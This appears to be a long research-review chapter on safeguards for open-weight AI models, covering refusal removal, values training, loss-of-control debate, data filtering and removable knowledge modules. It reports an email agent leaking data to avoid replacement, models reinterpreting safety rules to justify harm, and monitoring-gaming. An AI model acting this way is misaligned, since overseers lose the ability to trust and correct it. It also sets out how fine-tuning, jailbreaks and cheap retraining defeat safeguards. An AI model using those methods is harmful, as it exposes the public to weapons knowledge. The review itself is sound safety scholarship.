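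The safety gap is a model's effective dangerous capability without its safeguards minus its effective dangerous capability with them. Dombrowski and colleagues measured it in Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards changed it little. Compliance was typically below 5% with safeguards and as high as 95% without them. If every model complied 5% of the time with safeguards and 95% without, the smallest model's score (accuracy times compliance) would be 0.03 with safeguards and 0.52 without, and the largest model's would be 0.04 and 0.81. The gap would therefore grow from about 0.5 to about 0.77. The measured compliance rates varied more than this, but the gap widened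 with size in both families.

These scores probably understate the growth, because random guessing among four options gets a quarter of the answers right. With a correction for guessing, the smallest Llama model scored about 40% and the largest about 80%.

The guarded models scored roughly the same at every size because their refusals improved as their knowledge grew. A developer who tested only the guarded versions would have seen no increase in danger.

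An attacker who fine-tunes a model to get at its knowledge may also damage it. The fine-tuned Llama models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, though the loss shrank as the models got larger. Attackers can avoid this loss by using the method that needs no training, which had almost no effect on quality.

The exact figures call for caution. Multiplying the two scores assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and if it is less accurate, the estimate is too high. Picking the right option in a test is also much easier than building a weapon. One of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, complied far more often than the other models in its family, even with its safeguards in place. Both families date from 2024 and had ordinary safety training, so the results can't establish how a model with stronger safeguards would perform.

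Better refusal training widens the gap between the guarded and unguarded scores because it lowers the guarded score. A model that never refused anything would have no gap, so a wide gap does not indicate careless refusal training. To protect the public from hostile weight holders, a developer has to lower the unguarded score, which refusal training does not change.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those that can serve both harmful and legitimate ends). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test with it. The two models were only a few months apart in capability.

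GLM-5.2 seems to have had some refusal training. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 single requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the evaluators used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building exploits for known browser flaws, with up to 300 turns each. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

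GLM-5.2 apparently learned to decline requests that sound malicious, but not the same kind of work when the user doesn't mention a bad purpose. A competent attacker won't mention one, and neither will a defender, who builds exploits to find out which flaws are urgent. A stricter model would have turned the defender away too. The Next Web says GLM-5.2 was the Chinese model that Hugging Face's investigators used during the break-in by an OpenAI model.

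The comparison with American models makes their training look somewhat more effective than it is. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where the weights were the only safeguard, but used the American models through their providers' services with the filters on. Claude Opus 4.7 is also a closed model, so filters may have contributed to its refusals in SaferAI's test. They may also have contributed to the results of Fasano and colleagues, who report that the simple attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 all failed against safeguarded Claude models. These tests don't show how well Claude would refuse if its weights were on someone else's computer, and the evidence from Llama suggests that a determined thief would soon get it to answer harmful requests.

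### Weight holders who want the safeguards

Most people who download a model don't want to build a weapon with it. A hospital that adapts an open model to summarise patient notes, for example, wants it to report its uncertainty honestly and not conceal errors. For such users, trained behaviour has an advantage over filters because it comes with the download, needs no extra computing and works offline. The danger is that the hospital could accidentally damage this behaviour when adapting the model.

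Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken both refusals and trained values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining (2026)* describes an experiment that fine-tuned models on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry text, the kind of material a teaching company might use. The success rate of direct jailbreak attempts rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. The models' scores on tests of values also fell.

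The researchers then repeated the training with 3,000 safety examples mixed in, taken from the models' original post-training data. Jailbreak success stayed at about 2%, and the scores for values largely recovered. One safety example for every twenty chemistry samples was enough, which adds very little to the cost of fine-tuning. But downloaders usually don't have the original examples, because open-weight developers seldom publish their training data. A developer could release a small set of safety examples with the weights, along with instructions to mix them into any later training. This wouldn't stop hostile weight holders from removing the model's refusals, but conscientious ones could easily keep them.

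A repair of this kind may be incomplete. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reviews this work and reports that later fine-tuning to correct the problem did not carry over to situations unlike a chat. A hospital that tests its repaired model only by chatting with it could miss misbehaviour that appears when the model acts as an agent with access to patient records.

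People can also get a model with weakened safeguards without changing the weights themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a well-meaning company may unknowingly weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, then make it available to malicious users by publishing it or selling access.

Another kind of training may make good behaviour harder to remove. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes training a model to show beneficial traits through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. The researchers then applied harmful fine-tuning aimed at health questions to both this model and a version without the reinforcement learning.

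| Test outside health | Fall in score without reinforcement learning | Fall in score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with a model specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

These differences are large, and they come from fine-tuning meant to do damage. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning on mathematics might have worked as well. The researchers acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary.

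### Teaching values earlier

Refusal training comes late and is easily undone, which raises the question of whether developers should start it sooner. Ji and colleagues reported in 2025 that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. They found that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. A model sees most of its data at that stage, so a few thousand later examples can't easily override what it learned then.

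Tice and colleagues tested what this means for alignment. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices and behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They included news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

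The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an "AI assistant" a good action and a tempting bad one. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's. Some questions came from articles about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered similar scenarios. The rest came from textbooks, for which the researchers wrote no documents, so those questions test whether what the model learned from the documents carries over to other scenarios.

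| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. All four models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million conversations. When the researchers also prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

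The effect of the early training had therefore lasted through a great deal of later training. But this was the developers' own post-training, which also aimed at safety. A customer's fine-tuning on chemistry or insurance claims is a harder test, and a criminal's is much harder. Choosing between two written options is also easier than behaving well over a long task. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose badly less often than the model trained on ordinary text, which doesn't fit a simple account in which early lessons persist. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to correct.

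The experiment in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is closer to what a customer would do. Some of its models were trained on alignment data from the first token of pretraining. After the chemistry training, their scores on tests of values fell, as all the models' scores did, but stayed higher than the others'. They had no such advantage against jailbreaks, which every model became much worse at resisting. This evidence suggests that starting early helps a model's values survive ordinary fine-tuning but does little to preserve its refusals. Starting early would therefore be useful to the hospital but wouldn't help stop someone who wants a weapon.

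Few weight holders could afford to pretrain a model from scratch. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of the process, so a developer can start from an existing model. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to model specifications, documents in which a developer sets out how a model should behave and why. Li and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents discussing such a specification before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour.

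A model trained on examples to prefer cream cheese to Brie might learn a broader preference for affordable things, or for American things. Li and colleagues took two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained one on documents that explained the preference by affordability and the other on documents that explained it by American origin. They then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The documents determined what the models learned from those conversations. The first model went on to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second to favour pro-American positions in politics.

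In a more serious test, a model acted as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. It could try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. Midtraining on a specification followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the midtraining, fine-tuning on good conversations that included written reasoning reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. The method also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the kind of examples.

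The advantage of midtraining may not last at the scale of a leading developer. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples with reasoning, it behaved almost perfectly with or without the midtraining. They think harder tests are needed to distinguish the two versions. The wording of the specification also mattered. With a bare list of rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%.

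These experiments show that values learned from simple conversations can carry over to unfamiliar tasks, but they don't show that those values survive fine-tuning by someone else. Li and colleagues worked on models that Meta and Alibaba had published, so a capable holder of open weights can strengthen a model's values after release without waiting for the original developer. The method in the cheese experiment works equally well for teaching a model worse values.

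### Does open release make loss of control worse?

Trained values matter most if a model might act against its operators and resist correction. People who study open models disagree about whether publishing the weights makes this more likely. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework for lack of substantial evidence, but promise to add it if such evidence appears. By contrast, the online essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that the risk is far harder to reduce in systems built on open models than inside a laboratory, and that nobody has a workable plan for reducing it worldwide.

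On the day a model's weights are released, a downloaded copy has the same weights and tendencies as the developer's own copy, but someone else supervises it. A developer can watch its model, limit its access to tools and turn it off. After release, thousands of operators make those decisions separately, and some will fine-tune the model first. One possible advantage of open release is that an operator who loses control of a single copy may do less damage than a company that loses control of a model running for millions of customers.

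Tse and colleagues omit loss of control, but some of their own points are reasons to include it. They list the erosion of safeguards by harmless fine-tuning as an accident risk of open models. They also warn that flaws in a widely used base model can spread to many applications. One of their examples is an ability to game monitoring after deployment, which is exactly the behavior that people worried about loss of control have in mind. Their framework also takes its limits on unacceptable outcomes from a companion document that covers loss of control.

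Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with Z.ai, has tested for the risk in DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In the shutdown-script test, the model behaved better with the service's guardrails than without them. A single test with such uncertain results hardly counts as the substantial evidence that Tse and colleagues ask for, but it is a reason to look for such evidence.

Chinese policy offers little guidance. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for better measures against loss of control, but that officials allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 when they could have stopped it. Xi may also have meant more by "control" than control over a rogue AI system.

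The clearest drawback of open weights is that nobody can repair every copy. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that one fixed piece of text can get past the model's safeguards on many different requests and, once shared, will keep working on released copies indefinitely. According to The Next Web, the same group found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, but their developers can still patch them. Developers can likewise correct a flaw in a closed model's values, such as a habit of deceiving users in some rare situation, but they can't correct it in every copy of an open model.

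Openness also helps because more people can find flaws. Tse and colleagues note that outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's actual behaviour, and that some alignment research requires access to the weights. Casper, who spends much of the same talk on the dangers of open models, says it is hard to overstate how much good the safety research they allow may do. For example, in the work on refusals and values, Dombrowski and colleagues could measure the safety gap because Meta and Alibaba had published their models, and Li and colleagues used models from the same two companies.

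That benefit doesn't require every new frontier model to be open. Researchers developed these methods on models well behind the frontier, and they can test a method for teaching values on last year's weights. They need a new model only to study flaws peculiar to it, and its developer could give selected outsiders access before deciding whether to release the weights. Outside scrutiny also tends to improve the next model, whereas a developer that controls the current model can protect its users by repairing it centrally. The ability to repair a model matters more the more damage it could do before its successor arrives.

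Keeping the weights closed does not remove the danger either. The model that broke into Hugging Face was an experimental OpenAI model whose weights the company had not released.

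## Data filtering and removable knowledge modules

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, where anyone who removes the refusals can access it. With data filtering, the developer tries to keep that knowledge out by removing dangerous material from the training data before pretraining. Anyone with the weights who wants the knowledge then has to teach it to the model, which takes data, computing power and some skill.

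### From a hazard to a filtered corpus

The developer first decides what the model shouldn't learn. A workable target might be techniques for making viruses more infectious. Biology as a whole is too broad, because doctors and students need it. Experts then collect example documents, some that fall within the target and some that don't.

A training corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so filtering usually starts with a search for listed words. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on worrying topics in biology. Their final list had 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.

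A classifier then reviews the doubtful documents. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning a small language model on 198,184 labelled examples. Most of the hazardous examples were scientific papers, so the team also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, in case the same facts appeared online in another form. The classifier estimates the probability that each document is hazardous, and the developer chooses the threshold for rejection. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at about 1%, so a document passes only if the classifier rates it as almost certainly harmless.

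The developer removes the rejected documents and can replace them with others before pretraining as usual. O'Brien and colleagues chose replacements that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text roughly constant.

### Small error rates in a large corpus

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 400 million documents and one in a thousand is hazardous. The word list flags 98% of the hazardous documents and 8% of the harmless ones. The classifier then rejects 95% of the flagged hazardous documents and 2% of the flagged harmless ones.

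| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 400,000 | 399,600,000 |
| Word list flags | 392,000 | 31,968,000 |
| Classifier rejects | 372,400 | 639,360 |
| Training data keeps | 27,600 | 398,960,640 |

The filter removes more harmless documents than hazardous ones because there are so many harmless ones. This is probably acceptable, since the developer loses only 0.16% of the harmless text. If the developer skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list, only 8,000 hazardous documents would remain, but 32 million harmless ones would be lost, including much of the corpus's ordinary biology.

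The 27,600 hazardous documents that get through are a bigger worry. With ten times as much data and the same error rates, 276,000 would get through. That would be the same tiny share of the corpus, but larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn something. Short fragments can be enough. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence.

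Published accuracy figures can make a filter look more precise than it will be in use. On one test set, 44% of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' word list flagged were hazardous, but so were more than a third of all the documents in the set. In the invented corpus, where hazardous documents are rare, about 1% of the flagged documents are hazardous.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data. The "strong" filter dropped every document that the word list flagged, which removed 8% to 9% of the corpus. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, it also used the classifier and removed about 5% of documents.

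To see what the models had learned, the team used the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the test behind the safety gap measurements. The questions are easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team removed 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models all answered them correctly from the answer options alone. In a second version of the test, the researchers never show the model the options together and instead check which answer it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

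| Training data | Multiple choice | Options rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Filtering reduced the models' accuracy to about chance when they couldn't compare the options, and removed around half of their advantage over chance when they could. Averaged over four general tests, the weakly filtered model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one, and the strongly filtered model slightly lower. The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable, so the experiment is a limited guide to what filtering would remove from a more knowledgeable one.

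The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the missing topics. Each attack went through the papers twice, totalling 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the same attack on unfiltered models with circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that trains the model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. Attacks in earlier work had undone defences of this kind within several hundred steps, often far fewer. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the defences added after pretraining.

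Filtering also withstood harmless fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its patient notes is therefore unlikely to give it weapons knowledge by accident.

Circuit breaking was better at resisting prompts that included 16 worked examples, and the two defences together did best overall. The team also had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and mixed the results into the training data, hoping that this would make a model even harder to attack than leaving the information out. Instead, it often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models guess.

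Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter used 0.83% as much compute as training one model. Filtering the corpus took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. The team did all its pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract. The filter is therefore cheap for anyone already paying to pretrain a model, but it doesn't help a company that starts from someone else's weights.

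### Filters at AI companies

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions, was the most accurate on synthetic test documents but cost too much to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier was nearly as accurate. A model trained on data filtered with both scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The team suggests this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents used to compare the classifiers.

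With the small classifier alone, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss. But the 2.9-point drop is modest, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse it.

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of a released open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to a company statement quoted in Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, complained to Fortune that the big companies reveal almost nothing about this work. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked.

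Secrecy has a second drawback, because the same tools can remove more than weapons knowledge. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a word list can remove a historical event from a model's training data and that a classifier can remove a viewpoint. Someone who manipulates public data can also affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. A user may be unable to tell whether a gap in a model's knowledge is deliberate. Developers could publish a general description of what each filter targets without releasing the dangerous documents.

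### Filtering words instead of documents

An otherwise harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or drop all of it. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They replaced each unwanted token with a placeholder, did not train the model to predict it, and kept the rest of the document in the training data.

They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve ability in biology, a closely related subject. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens harmed biology less than removing documents did. They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, token filtering made training on medicine about 7,000 times less efficient, and document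 filtering about 30 times. Both figures grew with model size.

Refusal training worked better on the models with token filtering than on the unfiltered model, despite the worry that a model without medical knowledge couldn't learn to recognise and decline medical questions. This is useful because a developer will usually want refusals as well as filtering.

The figure of 7,000 describes the filter's effect on pretraining, not the resources needed for an attack, which are far smaller.

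### How much fine-tuning restores the knowledge

Several teams have measured how much data an attacker must train a filtered model on before it matches an unfiltered one of the same size. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medicine from models of up to a billion parameters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text.

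| Experiment | Parameters | Subject removed | Test of recovery | Tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical papers | 0.1 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Predicting biology articles | 85 to 92 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biothreat topics | Answering questions | About 305 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion |

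The figure for O'Brien and colleagues follows Maiwald and colleagues' reading of the experiment. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say their models withstood 305 million tokens.

The results differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so no single figure describes how tamper-resistant filtering is. Much of the difference probably comes from how filtering was tested. A model can get better at predicting medical papers from a little text, by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer expert questions. The filtered models also had to catch up with very different unfiltered baselines. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, even a billion-parameter model with token filtering caught up after only 0.23 million tokens.

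Glarou and Jaggi found a way to make their filtering harder to undo. They removed the most medical fifth of the corpus, then used some of the removed documents to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a medical document. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. In their smallest model, the increase was only threefold. Even 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, and an attacker could process that much text for very little money.

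Computing is cheap in the other experiments too. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand extra training steps cost an attacker very little, but argue that the dataset is the real obstacle. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and its associated collections of papers cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien's team expects truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

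This is a reasonable argument, but the $200,000 also paid for writing thousands of test questions. The papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, and an attacker who knew which ones mattered could get many of them for free. Someone with that much expertise may need the model's help less, so filtering is probably most effective against people who have computing skills but know little biology.

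Maiwald and colleagues studied data filtering in protein models, where the data to remove are easy to find. These models can help design medicines, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights, and two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were trained without some viral data as a safeguard. The researchers trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models and barely affected their performance on other proteins.

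Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which are mostly public, restored almost all of the lost capability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much bigger models. At these sizes, the filter offers little protection against anyone who can fine-tune a model. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models themselves or to the most sensitive biological data.

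### Handing the model the missing text

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, that experts could answer but other people would find hard. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to read and use a passage. An AI agent with a search tool could find such passages itself.

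Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summaries, but every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can search for a document can also read it without a model's help. That is true of a single fact on a single page, but it is less reassuring if the model can find fifty papers, explain them to a beginner and work out which results conflict.

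A company that hosts its model can use this weakness to its advantage. It could train a filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive documents only when a vetted scientist is using it. Everyone else would get a model that had never learned the material, so a jailbreak could extract much less.

### Whether danger comes apart from general ability

Filtering can only protect against dangers that depend on particular texts. Thinking Machines, which has released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that some dangers do. It rejects the common assumption that dangerous abilities simply grow with general intelligence. It says much of biology consists of experimental findings, such as which reagent works under which conditions. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily deduce them, so a developer might be able to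 withhold them without making the model worse at anything else.

Thinking Machines calls this a hypothesis and gives two reasons for doubt. A capable model might work out what the developer removed, and the line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too blurred to remove only the dangerous part.

*Deep Ignorance* can't show whether a model could work out the missing knowledge, because its models were small and had no training in extended reasoning. The protein experiment is a little more informative. It tested, among other things, how well models predict the effects of mutations on a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones gained about 36% as much accuracy on viral proteins as the unfiltered ones, despite never seeing a viral protein. When Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements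 of other proteins, it made up 63% of its original shortfall on viral ones. Knowledge of other proteins had partly made up for the missing viral data. Protein models don't reason in words, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a filter may protect less as a model's general ability improves.

Data filtering is harder to apply to hacking skills than to biology. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A developer could remove every hacking manual from the corpus and still produce a model that finds flaws in software, because a good programmer has to understand how programs fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites coding as a valuable ability that people could misuse for attacks, and notes that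 limiting such abilities can conflict with a developer's commercial aims. Filtering might remove details of particular tools or known flaws, but an agent can look those up.

Filtering is also poorly suited to removing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it, but can do without precise scientific facts. Shaping a model's values through its training data is therefore a different task from withholding knowledge.

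### Modules that a developer can delete

Data filtering withholds dangerous knowledge from every user, including the vaccine researcher who needs the missing virology. A developer who wanted one version for researchers and another for the public would have to pretrain two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which is designed to collect each kind of dangerous knowledge in its own removable part of the model during pretraining.

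The weights of a language model are arranged in layers. GRAM adds a few small groups of weights, called modules, to every layer, with one module for each sensitive subject. All the other weights form the core. In an experiment with four subjects, each layer combined its parts as follows:

output = core(h) + m₁·virology(h) + m₂·cybersecurity(h) + m₃·nuclear(h) + m₄·Lisp(h)

Here *h* is the layer's input, and each *m* is a switch set to 1 or 0. The programming language Lisp stood in for specialised code.

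Each change to the weights in training follows a gradient, a calculation of how changing each weight would affect the model's error. GRAM is a form of gradient routing, which means that the subject of the text decides which weights may change:

- When the text is about virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the error, while the core learns only half the time. The other modules are off and don't change.
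- When the text is general, the core makes the prediction and learns. One time in five, a randomly chosen module joins in, so that the core gets used to working with modules both on and off.
- When nobody has labelled the text, every module is on and all the weights can change.

The developer can adjust the proportions. If the core learns from virology text more often, the full model gets better at virology, but more of that knowledge is stored in weights that remain after the module is removed.

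The developer removes a subject by setting its switch to 0 or deleting the module. With four modules, each either present or absent, one training run gives 16 versions of the model, while filtering would need 16 separate runs.

### What removal achieved

Roland and colleagues measured performance with a "compute ratio". A ratio of 0.6 means a model predicts text on a given subject as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. Ideally, the ratio is close to 1 for subjects the developer keeps and much lower for those it removes.

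The first experiments used children's stories and treated four topics as if they were dangerous. With a topic's module on, GRAM's ratio on that topic averaged 0.95, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on data with the other topics filtered out. In one version without the module for stories about deadlines, the ratio on those stories was 0.61, slightly lower than the 0.65 for a model trained with them filtered out. The ratios are fairly high even for removed topics because much of the skill of predicting a story doesn't depend on its topic.

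A more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of the four technical subjects. Deleting a module again lowered performance on its subject about as much as filtering did, with little effect on general text. The cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers and tested on how well the model predicted more of them, so a model that does badly on this test might still be good at breaking into computers.

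GRAM did better than filtering when many labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from a random half of the data, so an ordinary filter let half of the dangerous text through. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, most of the learning from unlabelled virology text seems to happen there too. Shilov and colleagues had seen the same effect with an earlier form of gradient routing. A real classifier, however, is most likely to miss unusual documents, and Roland and colleagues say they still need to study errors of that kind.

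The researchers also trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, but they still did better on those subjects than smaller models did. The researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to keep, which they attributed to its settings.

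### One training run, a hosted model and an open one

Suppose a company trains a model with a virology module. It could host the full model for vaccine laboratories whose identity it has checked, and a version with the module switched off for everyone else. It could also publish the weights with the module removed. Roland and colleagues mention this use for open releases, though they have not tried it on a model that people would want to use.

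The company would have to delete the module from the published file. If it only set the switch to 0, a downloader could set it back to 1. Once the module is deleted, the protection again depends on how easily fine-tuning can restore the knowledge it contained.

Roland and colleagues tested this with a small attack of 512 passages, or about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted the attack about as well as filtering did, but a method that suppresses knowledge after training was mostly reversed. The attack used about a six-hundredth as much text as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to bring back some of the knowledge. They also used the same amount of attack text for every model, so it was a smaller share of the training data for larger models, which may account for some of the apparent improvement with size.

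The missing knowledge could also reach the open version through the hosted one. A vetted customer could save the full model's answers about virology and use them to fine-tune the open version. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained an open model on a frontier model's harmless replies, and their results suggest that this could work even if filters blocked the most dangerous answers. Identity checks and monitoring on the full model would therefore help protect the open one too.

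GRAM also protects less against theft than filtering does. When a developer filters the data for its only model, no copy with the dangerous knowledge exists. With GRAM, the developer keeps the full model on its servers, and a thief who takes it gets every module. The developer could store the modules separately and load them only for vetted customers, which would at least reduce the number of machines that hold every module.

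A simpler design gave similar results in most of the tests. The developer pretrains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each sensitive subject. The developer can then publish the filtered model and keep the add-ons on its own servers. But performance fell when the researchers used several add-ons at once, and the filtered model still learned from any dangerous text that wasn't labeled. A developer with good labels and only one sensitive subject might reasonably prefer this design, because it doesn't require changing how the main model learns.

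Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows how the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant would affect the modules. It might spread virology knowledge back into the core or separate that knowledge from the core more sharply.

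With either filtering or GRAM, the developer has to decide which subjects are dangerous before pretraining, often long before it knows what the finished model can do. If it recognises a new danger later, it must either pretrain again or try to remove the knowledge from the trained model.

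## Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

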